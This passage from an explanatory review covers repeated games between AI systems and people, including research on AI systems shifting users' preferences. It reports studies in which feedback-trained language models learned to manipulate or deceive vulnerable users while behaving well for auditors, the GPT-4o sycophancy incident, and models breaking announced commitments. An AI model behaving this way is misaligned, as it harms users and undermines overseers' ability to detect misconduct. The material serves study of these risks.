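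The learning human did worst in battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different meeting point. In some settings without memory, the human gave way to the AI about 90% of the time and otherwise insisted on their own favourite, which earned them nothing. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, since both options were so far above the reference point that they looked almost equally good. The simulated human is also programmed to choose nearly at random whenever two values are within 0.1 of each other, so the result may depend on that rule.

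Across all the games, the AI had no clear advantage in rewards. In chicken, the learning human sometimes did better than the AI. The AI also gave way to the human who knew the payoffs, but mainly because that human acted like a Stackelberg leader and never backed down. The AI did not plan how its moves would shift anyone's reference point, so the simulations do not show how much it could gain from such planning.

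### Preferences that change during the interaction

A moving reference point changes how a person judges the same payoffs, but it follows a fixed formula. Carroll and colleagues introduce a more general model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and transitions of an ordinary Markov decision process, and adds a set of possible reward functions. The person's cognitive state, written θ, determines which of these they currently use to judge what the AI does. It can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each AI action can change both the outside world and θ:

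(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is how the person would rate the step from state s to state s′ under action a if their cognitive state were θ. The same step can therefore have several ratings, and the designer has to decide which ones count.

In their main example, an AI decides in each round whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he believes them in the next round. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views. These are his ratings:

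| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the interaction lasts three rounds. The total rating of each policy depends on which of Bob's preferences the AI uses:

| Preferences used to judge every round | AI never shows them | AI always shows them |
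|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| His preferences at the time | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| His final preferences | 30 | 300 |

An AI that tries to satisfy Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone, but one that tries to satisfy his current or final preferences turns him into a believer. An AI in the U/D game has a more direct incentive to change the human's preferences, because the change raises its own payoff whether or not the human is later glad of it.

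Optimizing for a person's initial preferences is not safe either. If Bob had started as a believer, the AI would have kept him one, and would have drawn him back if he had changed his mind by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates another problem. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life it helped him choose.

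### How far ahead the AI plans

When each round is scored by Bob's current preferences, the AI's planning horizon determines whether it influences him. Over one round, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Over two rounds, the totals are 0 and 20. Influence first scores higher at three rounds, with 100 against 30.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average rating after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximizes current ratings will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead, because the gain recurs every round and eventually exceeds the initial loss. A similar calculation applies to an AI that maximizes its own payoff. In the U/D game, a preference shift raises the AI's payoff from 1 to 3 per round.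 If causing the shift lowers its total payoff by 20, the shift is worthwhile only over more than ten rounds.

A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer to carry out. But it can make the AI ignore the later costs of influence. An AI that maximizes only the next rating will choose clickbait because people like it at first, even though they later lose trust in the recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. And if the AI uses final preferences, it can gain from influencing Bob even in a single round.

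### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three above. They measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This baseline can be hard to define for a system that always has to recommend something.

| What the AI aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| High ratings by current preferences | It makes Bob a believer if it plans at least three rounds ahead |
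| High ratings by final preferences | It makes Bob a believer even in one round, because his earlier objections do not count |
| High ratings by initial preferences | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
| High ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and cannot help people improve on those preferences |
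| High current ratings, without altering how preferences would have developed | It rules out helpful influence, and often only inaction is left |
| A high rating in the present round only | It still serves clickbait, and is less capable of useful long-term plans |
| High ratings by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change the person, as with Derek |
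| A policy that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | One version's objection is enough to block it, so it does nothing for Bob |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence that every version of the person welcomes. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. It protects people best when these versions largely agree. It may permit little of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot would do, since their purpose is to change people.

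These examples are invented, and a list of eight failures does not prove that a ninth objective would also fail. Carroll and colleagues give a stronger argument that no formula will be enough. They describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when tired but welcomes them once she has energy. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the ratings will treat the two alike. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs a reason that is not in the ratings.

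### Training on user feedback

Developers have to choose which preferences count, even if they never state the choice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to using current preferences, because people click based on how they feel at that moment. Developers usually train language models on ratings that people give after reading a response, which is closer to using final preferences. A response can then earn a high rating by flattering the reader or hiding information from them.

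In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

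A related problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept such behaviour in check. The incident shows that people's ratings can reward flattery outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences. Users may have liked or believed the praise while still wanting the same things as before.

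## Language-model agents playing repeatedly with people

Training on user feedback, as in the GPT-4o update, changes a language model for all of its users. A model can also adapt to one person after its training has ended, because each reply depends on the text it is given, called its context. If the context holds the last ten rounds of a game, the model can respond to how this person has played. ShapeLLM, by contrast, adapted by updating the shaper's parameters after each trial.

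A model's context normally ends with the conversation, but the software around the model can save notes and add them to the next conversation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small memory of this kind for games between language models. After each round, every model rates its trust in each of the other players from 1 to 5 and adds a short comment, for example that the player announced one action and chose another. These notes appear in its instructions for the next round. A shop's negotiating agent could keep similar notes on a customer for months.

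Unlike most of the agents in earlier sections, a language-model agent can also influence people through conversation. It can ask what a person wants, propose a plan, or explain how it will respond to each move.

A model with a record of earlier games does not necessarily use it well. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate over the same item 20 times, with all their earlier negotiations in context. They tried 49 pairings of instructions, such as being cunning or valuing fairness. In most pairings, the first agent did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The agents could still have learned something, because both had the record and were dividing a fixed gain, so their improvements could have offset each other.

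### Simulating the counterpart before replying

Liu and colleagues get better results by having the agent do more computation before each message. In their main game, an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's figure. A deal at 50 gives the seller 7 and the buyer 13, while no deal gives both nothing. When the buyer is the AI agent, it prepares each message in four steps:

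1. A second language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarizes how the seller bargains, and takes on the seller's role.
2. The buyer's model thinks of five different strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. For each draft, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The buyer sends the draft that earned it the most in simulation.

Suppose the seller has often refused a first offer of 46 and then settled for 50. If the simulated seller does the same, a draft that opens at 46 earns the buyer 13. A draft that opens at 55 gets immediate agreement but earns only 8, so the buyer sends the draft that opens at 46.

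The method is based on smooth fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player best-responds, with some random noise, to the other player's average behaviour so far. In a simple game, the player can count how often each action has occurred. Sentences rarely repeat exactly, so the method replaces the count with a model that imitates the seller. When this model is unsure how the seller would reply, it is instructed to predict a reply that favours the buyer. This encourages the buyer to try untested offers.

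A poor imitation of the opponent makes the simulated results unreliable. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a draft's expected reward is at most the sum of the imitation errors over the opponent's remaining turns. If five turns remain and the model's probability for any kind of reply is off by up to 5 percentage points, the expected reward can be off by up to a quarter of the reward range. In their tests, the simulations became more accurate as the record grew.

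The opponents in these tests were language models that also kept a record of past negotiations. When Qwen3 was the buyer, simulation's gain over plain play was about two and a half times that of the next best method. Its advantage was less clear in other tests. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the seller, simulation did no better than a version that skipped the separate strategies in step 2. When Llama 3.3 moved second in a trading game, three simpler methods had higher average gains, though the differences were within the margin of error.

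This agent steers the seller within a negotiation by choosing each message based on the replies it expects. But its simulations stop when the current negotiation ends, so it ignores how a concession now affects what the seller will expect in later negotiations. A patient opponent could in principle steer the agent too, because it responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. The opponent would build up a misleading record, as the leader does in the two-halves game.

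The method needs much less data about people than the adversary in the bandit task did. It needs only a general-purpose language model and transcripts of one counterpart. But no people took part, so these results do not show whether a language model can imitate a person well enough for the method to work.

### Finding patterns in an opponent's play

Some indirect evidence suggests that models read opponents better than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models at rock-paper-scissors. Both groups played 300-round games against the same set of 15 simple programs, not against each other, earning 3 points for a win and losing 1 for a defeat. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as choosing whatever beats the player's last move. Others looked for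 patterns in the player's moves and played against them.

Choosing at random earns an average of two thirds of a point per round, while a player who works out one of the fixed patterns can earn at least 2.6. The strongest models won more often than people and could beat more complex programs.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's moves. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both tracked the opponent, but Gemini's did so in more detail. Gemini's program also learned from what unchosen moves would have earned, and the weight δ in experience-weighted attraction measures this kind of learning.

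The models learned from round to round in these games, but their opponents were easier to predict than a person, who can change tactics or start playing at random after repeated losses. The differences in play also suggest that a language model simulating a human opponent may play more like a language model than a person, unless the record of past play corrects it.

### A prisoner's dilemma with chat

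Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested how people respond when a model can talk to them. The 234 participants, from two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average.

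Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. The model could use everything that had happened in the current game, but the experimenters reset it before the next one, so it could not carry over anything it had learned about a person.

| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated | Participants' main strategies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | Always defect 40%, grim trigger 40% |
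| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 84% | Grim trigger 56%, always cooperate 14% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | Always cooperate 40%, the rest spread over several rules |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | Tit-for-tat 40%, grim trigger 28% |

(Grim trigger means cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting for the rest of the game.)

One conversation before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The likely reason is that GPT-5.2 explained its policy. It stated a recognizable rule, most often tit-for-tat, in 98% of its messages before a game, while participants did so in only 21% of theirs.

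A participant who believes the AI will play tit-for-tat has good reason to cooperate. Steady cooperation earns 30 points a round, or 150 over an average game of five rounds. Constant defection earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105. The difference was worth £3.60 if the experimenters picked that game for payment.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 played in much the same way, but participants had to work out its policy from its moves. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. With a single chat before each game, the figure was already 79% in the first three. In the chat, the AI steered people openly by telling them the rule that made cooperation their best response. They could therefore learn quickly what a silent leader has to teach through rounds with lower payoffs.

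Once people could chat, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. The difference of 8 percentage points was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051), and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

Third, people used different strategies against the AI than against another person. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, and unconditional cooperation was the most common against the AI. The evidence is strong that tit-for-tat fell, from 40% to zero (P = 0.001), but weaker that unconditional cooperation rose, from 15% to 40% (P = 0.062). Until the other player defects, someone who would retaliate behaves the same as someone who always cooperates, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. Only about one round in six came after a defection, so the two kinds of player would look the same in most of the data.

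In Anwar and Georgalos's study, players followed through on 94–98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but only half of their threats to punish. These rates pool messages from GPT-5.2 and the human participants. With chat before every round, 64% of GPT-5.2's messages contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of the participants', so the rate for threats mostly describes GPT-5.2.

The test may also exaggerate how often the AI was bluffing. When a player made a threat after the other player had defected in the previous round, the test counted the threat as kept only if the player who made it then defected. If GPT-5.2 forgave that defection and threatened to punish the next one, the test would count its threat as broken.

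The AI did not gain at people's expense in this experiment. When cooperation broke down, the participant had usually defected first. This happened in 99.6% of cases without chat, and in 82% or 95% with it, depending on how often they chatted. A first defection against a cooperating AI gave the participant 37 points and the AI none. Anwar and Georgalos connect this with Karpus and colleagues' earlier finding that people are keen to exploit benevolent machines.

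It is still uncertain how much it matters whether the partner is a human or an AI. The March 2026 version of the paper covered only the 126 people who had chatted with the AI and compared them with human pairs from an older experiment. It concluded that people cooperate with AI but do not trust it as they trust each other. That conclusion disappeared when the researchers added human pairs of their own, who cooperated less than the earlier pairs. But the new pairs had only 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people facing the AI had 120.

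The new human pairs and the group without chat also played at a different university from the other participants. That could account for part of a small difference between partners, but it is less likely to explain why cooperation was 35 percentage points higher with chat.

### Bargaining over 100 points

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides could do well by cooperating. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used a game in which a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. In Osaka, 78 participants each played ten rounds, with 100 points to divide in each round. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer. After each refusal, the first player's points are worth 60% of what they were before, and the second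 player's are worth 40%.

If both players cared only about money, we could work out the first offer by working backward from the final stage. There, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points to match that, and would keep 40, worth 16 after one delay. The first player would therefore offer 16 points at the start.

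Participants played against other people, against GPT-5.4, or against GPT-5.4 whose earnings might go to another participant. In the last group, each participant's bonus was equally likely to depend on their own earnings or on what an AI in the same role had earned from someone else. Everyone who faced the AI knew which model it was.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, another person may benefit |
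|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that participants accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Participants' average earnings as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Participants' average earnings as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI less than they offered other people. A possible human beneficiary did not make them significantly more generous, but it did make them more willing to accept low offers, so they reached agreement sooner. Without a beneficiary, they took about as long to agree with the AI as with a person.

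GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. Refusing it could not earn the second player more, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. Yet when the AI had no human beneficiary, participants refused 14% of its low offers, giving up money much as the students did against extortion.

When the AI's points might go to another person, participants refused only three of 126 low offers. Concern for that person is a plausible explanation, because participants in this group had less to lose on average by refusing, as their own earnings counted only half the time. But the instructions did not say explicitly that the AI's points might go to someone else, and many participants said that the rule had little effect on their choices. If the effect is real, a company could make its agent's low offers more acceptable by saying that a small trader will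 receive the money, which would be manipulation if it were false.

GPT-5.4's memory covered earlier offers within a round but nothing from previous rounds. It kept offering 40 even though participants accepted almost all of its low offers in later rounds. An agent with a longer memory might have tried offering less. The participants did adapt, lowering their own opening offers as the experiment went on.

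The AI also bargained poorly when it moved second. It refused 41 of participants' opening offers (about 16%), and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. Averaged over both roles, participants earned 46.5 points a round against the ordinary AI and 44.7 against a person, so there is no sign that the AI gained at their expense overall.

A model may do better in other kinds of bargaining. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bought goods from language-model suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers.

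Before playing, people expected the AI's offers to be higher and agreement to take longer than they did. Afterwards, they reported less anger and disappointment than people who had faced a human. In the last five rounds, they also accepted low offers more readily than people facing a human did.

Fu and colleagues suggest that an unfair offer seems less intentional when it comes from a machine. If so, people might put up less resistance to an AI that tries to extort them. But Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing a repeated ultimatum game refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a human.

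In both experiments, the AI started afresh after each game or round. The experiments show how people respond to a language model's policy but do not test whether a model can learn to steer a particular person over time.

### When models break their word

A model's statements can steer a person only if the person believes them. Shi and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick do what they announce. Groups of five models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then made its choice.

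The clearest results come from a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering an expensive meal raises a diner's payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2. Each diner gets 3 if all five order cheap meals and 2 if all five order expensive ones.

Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ordered something other than what they had announced in 97% of cases, usually as they had privately planned. The rate did not fall over the ten rounds. They gained nothing from this, since they all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that.

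In mixed groups, agents earned more by breaking their announcements. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged a payoff of 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive meal and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. The payoff gaps lasted for all ten rounds, but they were much smaller in the other games.

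No people took part, but someone who believed a model's announcements could end up in Llama's position. The participants in the prisoner's dilemma did rely on what GPT-5.2 told them, and it largely kept to its stated rules in that game. The difference may be that in a two-player game, a person can punish the one who broke the agreement, whereas a diner who retaliates with an expensive order hurts the whole table.

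The instructions in the restaurant game may also have encouraged deception, because they told each model to maximize its own outcome and to plan separately what it would do and what it would say. Even under those instructions, GPT-5.2 went against only 15% of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. A model's honesty in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

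## Equilibria when both sides try to steer

A person who knows that an AI is learning from their choices can make choices to influence its later behaviour. Suppose the AI in the U/D game plays D 51% of the time. The human then averages 0.51 a round from R and 0.49 from L, so switching to L lowers their payoff by only 0.02 a round, while it lowers the AI's by 2. If ten rounds of L led the AI to play D every time, the human would lose 0.2 over those rounds and then gain 0.49 in every later round by returning to R.

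The human loses so little by holding out because the AI has left them almost no reason to prefer R. But holding out benefits the human only if the AI adjusts, which the extortionate programs in the student experiments could not do.

### Refusing offers to train an AI

There is some evidence that people are less willing to accept unfair offers when they think an AI is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people respond to offers in ultimatum games. According to TRIADS, the university programme that funded the work, the experimenters told one group of the 213 participants that their responses would train an AI. That group rejected unfair offers more often than the control group. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) describes five further studies in which the same researchers found that people change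 their behaviour to instil the routines they want in an AI.

Rejecting $2 out of $10 costs a person $2. If it raises later offers to $4, one later round makes up the loss. But in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that they continued the behaviour when there was no longer a reason for it. Refusing out of habit can still improve later offers, because an AI that learns from refusals will respond to them whatever the person's reason.

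### Exaggerating a need

A person can also act as if they wanted something different. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) analyses a game in which two players contribute towards a target that only the follower knows. Each player's payoff falls as their own contribution or the shortfall grows. We can treat the AI as the leader and the human as the follower. In the simplest version, the AI contributes one fifth of what it believes the target to be, and the human's best response is to contribute half of what remains.

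If the target is 1 and the AI knows this, the AI contributes 0.2, the human contributes 0.4, and the human's cost is 0.32. If the AI believed the target was 2, it would contribute 0.4, and the human's cost would fall to 0.18. To create that belief, the human has to contribute 0.5 more than their best response while the AI is learning, which adds 0.5 to their cost in each such round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the AI learns (these figures ignore noise in what the AI observes):

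| How the AI learns | What exaggeration achieves |
|---|---|
| From one round, then never updates | The human recovers the cost in four later rounds |
| From ten rounds, then never updates | The human recovers the cost in 36 later rounds |
| From every round, without end | The human has to keep exaggerating, and does best to overstate the target by about 15%, which cuts their cost by only 4% |

Güçlü and colleagues prove a more general result by limiting the total loss the follower can take on through such deviations. If the limit is zero, the leader's total loss from not knowing the target grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With larger limits, the leader's loss grows in proportion to the limit. A follower whose limit grows in proportion to the length of the game can therefore keep the leader's average loss from approaching zero, however the leader forms its estimates.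 The proof assumes a fixed incentive rule, so it does not cover a leader that redesigns the rule in response.

Manipulation can even help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's learning method is biased, and the follower's deviations cancel part of the bias. A small budget then reduces the leader's loss, while a larger one increases it.

### How long a false profile stays unprofitable

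*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices, such as cycling, and pays more to those who need more persuading. A keen cyclist might imitate a reluctant one to get a larger subsidy. In earlier models, the regulator believed whatever profile the person reported. Here, the regulator infers the profile from the person's choices, so a keen cyclist who pretends to be reluctant has to keep giving up rides they would have enjoyed.

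The cost of imitation starts in the first period, but the gain builds up only as the regulator sees more choices. Araldo and colleagues prove that in period t the gain is at most R × √(IE × (t − 1)/2). R is the difference, to someone playing the false profile, between the highest and lowest subsidy. IE measures how much a single choice can reveal about which profile the person is following. If CM is the lowest possible cost of imitation per period, imitation is unprofitable in every period for which

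t < 1 + (2/IE) × (CM/R)²

For example, suppose a keen cyclist values a ride at £2 more than the alternative and cycles on 80% of trips. Reluctant cyclists cycle on 60% of trips, and the regulator pays them £1 a ride but pays keen cyclists nothing. If we ignore the effect of the subsidy on how often people cycle, CM is 40p, R is 60p and IE is about 0.092. The limit is then 10.7, so imitating a reluctant cyclist loses money on each of the first ten trips. Once the regulator is fully convinced that the keen cyclist is reluctant, the cyclist gains 20p a trip.

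Araldo and colleagues emphasize that uncertainty about a person's profile can help the regulator by making manipulation less attractive. With CM and R fixed, halving IE roughly doubles the limit. But a more similar profile is also easier to imitate. If reluctant cyclists cycled on 70% of trips, IE would fall to about 0.026, but the limit would be only seven trips.

In simulations based on travel choices in London, honest behaviour earned more than imitation when the regulator had to learn, but less when the regulator accepted false profiles at once. The highest subsidy was about 90p, and people received it only when they cycled. Someone imitating a committed driver would rarely collect it, so the simulation may be an easy test for honest behaviour.

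The model also assumes that a person chooses one profile and sticks to it, so they can't pretend to be a reluctant cyclist until the subsidy rises and then cycle whenever it suits them. Araldo and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that people have a limited ability to plan, but software acting on a person's behalf might not have that limitation.

### Misreporting to your own agent

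People can also steer each other through learning agents that play on their behalf. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each tell their own no-regret agent what the outcomes are worth and then leave it to play. In one of their games, the row user's payoff comes first:

| | Column agent plays Left | Column agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
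| Row agent plays Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

This is an opposing-interests game because the row user prefers the outcomes on one diagonal and the column user prefers those on the other. Only the row user knows the true value of the 2, and only the column user knows the true value of the 3.

If both users tell the truth, the agents keep changing their play, but in the long run the row agent plays Top two thirds of the time and the column agent plays Left 40% of the time. The row user averages 0.2 and the column user 0.33.

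Now suppose the row user reports the 2 as 1. The effect on play has to pass through the other agent:

1. Top looks less attractive to the row agent, so it plays Bottom more often.
2. The column agent earns 3 when it answers Bottom with Left, so it plays Left more often.
3. As Left becomes more common, the row agent returns to Top. Its long-run share of Top is again two thirds, because only that share makes the column agent indifferent between Left and Right.
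4. The column agent's share of Left settles at one half, which makes the row agent indifferent under the false payoff.

The row agent plays Top exactly as often as before, so the whole gain comes from the change in the column agent's play. At these frequencies, the row user earns an average of 1 when the column agent plays Left and loses 0.33 when it plays Right. The column agent now plays Left ten percentage points more often, which raises the row user's average from 0.2 to 0.33. The column user still gets 0.33.

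An agent given the true payoffs could not keep this gain. When the column agent plays Left with probability one half, Top would give the agent a higher payoff than Bottom, so it would play Top more often and cause the column agent to return to Right. The false report stops the agent from taking a short-term gain that would change the column agent's behaviour.

### The equilibrium of the reporting game

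The column user can lie too. The table shows the long-run results for several pairs of reports.

| Row user reports the 2 as | Column user reports the 3 as | Share of Top | Share of Left | Row user's average | Column user's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 67% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 (true) | 67% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (true) | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
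| 3 | 1/3 | 40% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Each user's report determines only the other agent's frequencies. The row user wants more Left when the share of Top is above 40%, and less Left when it is below. The column user wants less Top when the share of Left is above one third, and more Top when it is below. When the share of Top is 40% and the share of Left is one third, neither user can gain by changing their report, so the last row is the Nash equilibrium of the reporting game.

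Both users now lie, yet each earns what they would have earned if both had told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every opposing-interests game where each player has two actions. Both users telling the truth is still not an equilibrium in this game, because either could gain by being the only one to lie.

In other games, the lies do change what people earn. Kolumbus and Nisan also study two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. If one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. In their example, this raises the first firm's profit from 0.028 to 0.031 and lowers the honest firm's to 0.016. In equilibrium, both firms understate their costs and each earns 0.020. Their customers gain because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

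Lies can also produce cooperation. In the U/D game, the AI's owner could tell the agent that its payoff at DL is 5 instead of 0. Against a no-regret learner, the agent would then play D half the time and the learner would play R 80% of the time. The owner would average 2.1 and the human 0.5. More extreme lies would bring the owner's average close to the Stackelberg value of 2.5.

If the human also uses a no-regret agent, they can respond by understating their payoff from DR. Reporting it as 0.25 instead of 1 would make the AI play D more often, in 80% of rounds, and raise the human's average payoff to 0.68. As both lies become more extreme, play approaches DR in every round, which gives the owner 2 and the human 1. Kolumbus and Nisan give a similar game in which both users do better when both lie than when both tell the truth.

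These results describe long games between regret-minimizing agents whose users understand the game well enough to choose a useful lie about their preferences. No people took part. Someone who plays for themselves has no agent to mislead, so they have to act out the false preferences move by move, as in the cycling example.

### Choosing the AI's objective

An owner who reports a false payoff gives the agent a utility function that differs from their own. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that people can gain by delegating bargaining to someone with different incentives. The ideal delegate is usually less desperate to reach a deal than the person they represent.

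Suppose a person and an AI agent have to divide 100 points, and the agent prefers no deal to any share below 70. A person who knows this does best to offer 70 and keep 30. But if the person sends an agent with the same demand, the two demands add up to 140 and both sides get nothing. Hadfield and Koh call the choice of agents' objectives a preference selection game, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from agreement.

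*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of distortion helps the player because of how others respond.

This works only if the others can observe or infer the distorted objective. If the person does not know that the AI demands 70, they will offer it the same 60 they would offer an ordinary agent, and the AI will refuse an offer its owner would have gladly accepted. When the objective cannot affect the counterpart's behaviour, the owner does best with an agent that maximizes the owner's utility.

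In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion about how preferences evolve. In their model, people act on their preferences, but their true payoffs determine which preferences spread through the population. A stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, and it must be efficient if everyone can. Their players meet at random, so the model does not cover a person who learns about the same AI over many rounds.

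### How a counterpart could learn the objective

An announcement is not enough, because the owner of the AI in the U/D game could announce that the agent gets a bonus for playing D, then deploy an ordinary agent that answers R with U. Hadfield and Koh note that programs may be able to avoid this problem by reading each other's source code, and that Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can support cooperation even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. But a person has no source code for the AI to read, and reading the AI's code may not tell the person much because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, even developers cannot be sure what today's agents are optimizing.

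An agent's objective might also change after the person has verified it. Hadfield and Koh describe an agent that chooses new preferences for the next period to better serve its current preferences. If the agent can change its preferences again after the person has moved, the earlier choice doesn't commit it to anything.

Over many rounds, the counterpart can respond to the agent's behaviour without knowing its objective. In the opposing-interests game, the column agent never sees the row user's false report, but the lie still works because the column agent learns from the row agent's moves. A person could respond in the same way, given enough rounds to notice the pattern.

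Limiting what the agent remembers can also help its owner. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent might strategically choose not to record new information. If people could see that an AI kept no record of their refusals, they would have no reason to refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. The AI would know less about them, but it would be harder for them to train.

### The folk theorem

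The reporting game has an essentially unique equilibrium because the agents follow fixed learning rules once the users have made their reports. Many more outcomes are possible when two players both plan far ahead in a game with no known last round. According to the folk theorem, if they are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that the game can produce those averages and each player gets more than the other could hold them down to.

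In the U/D game, the human can hold the AI to 1 by always playing L. The AI can hold the human to 0.5 by choosing randomly between U and D with equal probability. There are therefore equilibria in which the AI averages anything between 1 and 2.5 and the human anything between 0.5 and 1, as long as the total does not exceed 3. These are two of them:

| | An equilibrium that favours the human | An equilibrium that favours the AI |
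|---|---|---|
| AI's plan | D every round | Repeat D, D, D, U, U |
| Human's plan | R every round | R every round |
| If the AI plays U out of turn | The human plays L from then on | The human plays L from then on |
| If the human plays L first | The AI ignores it | The AI randomizes evenly from then on |
| Average payoffs (AI, human) | 2, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |

In the first equilibrium, the AI can gain 1 immediately by playing U unexpectedly, but it then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 1 from UL instead of 2 from DR. In the second, the human can gain 1 by playing L when U is due, but then loses 0.1 in every later round. The human will follow the AI's plan if they care enough about what happens more than ten rounds ahead.

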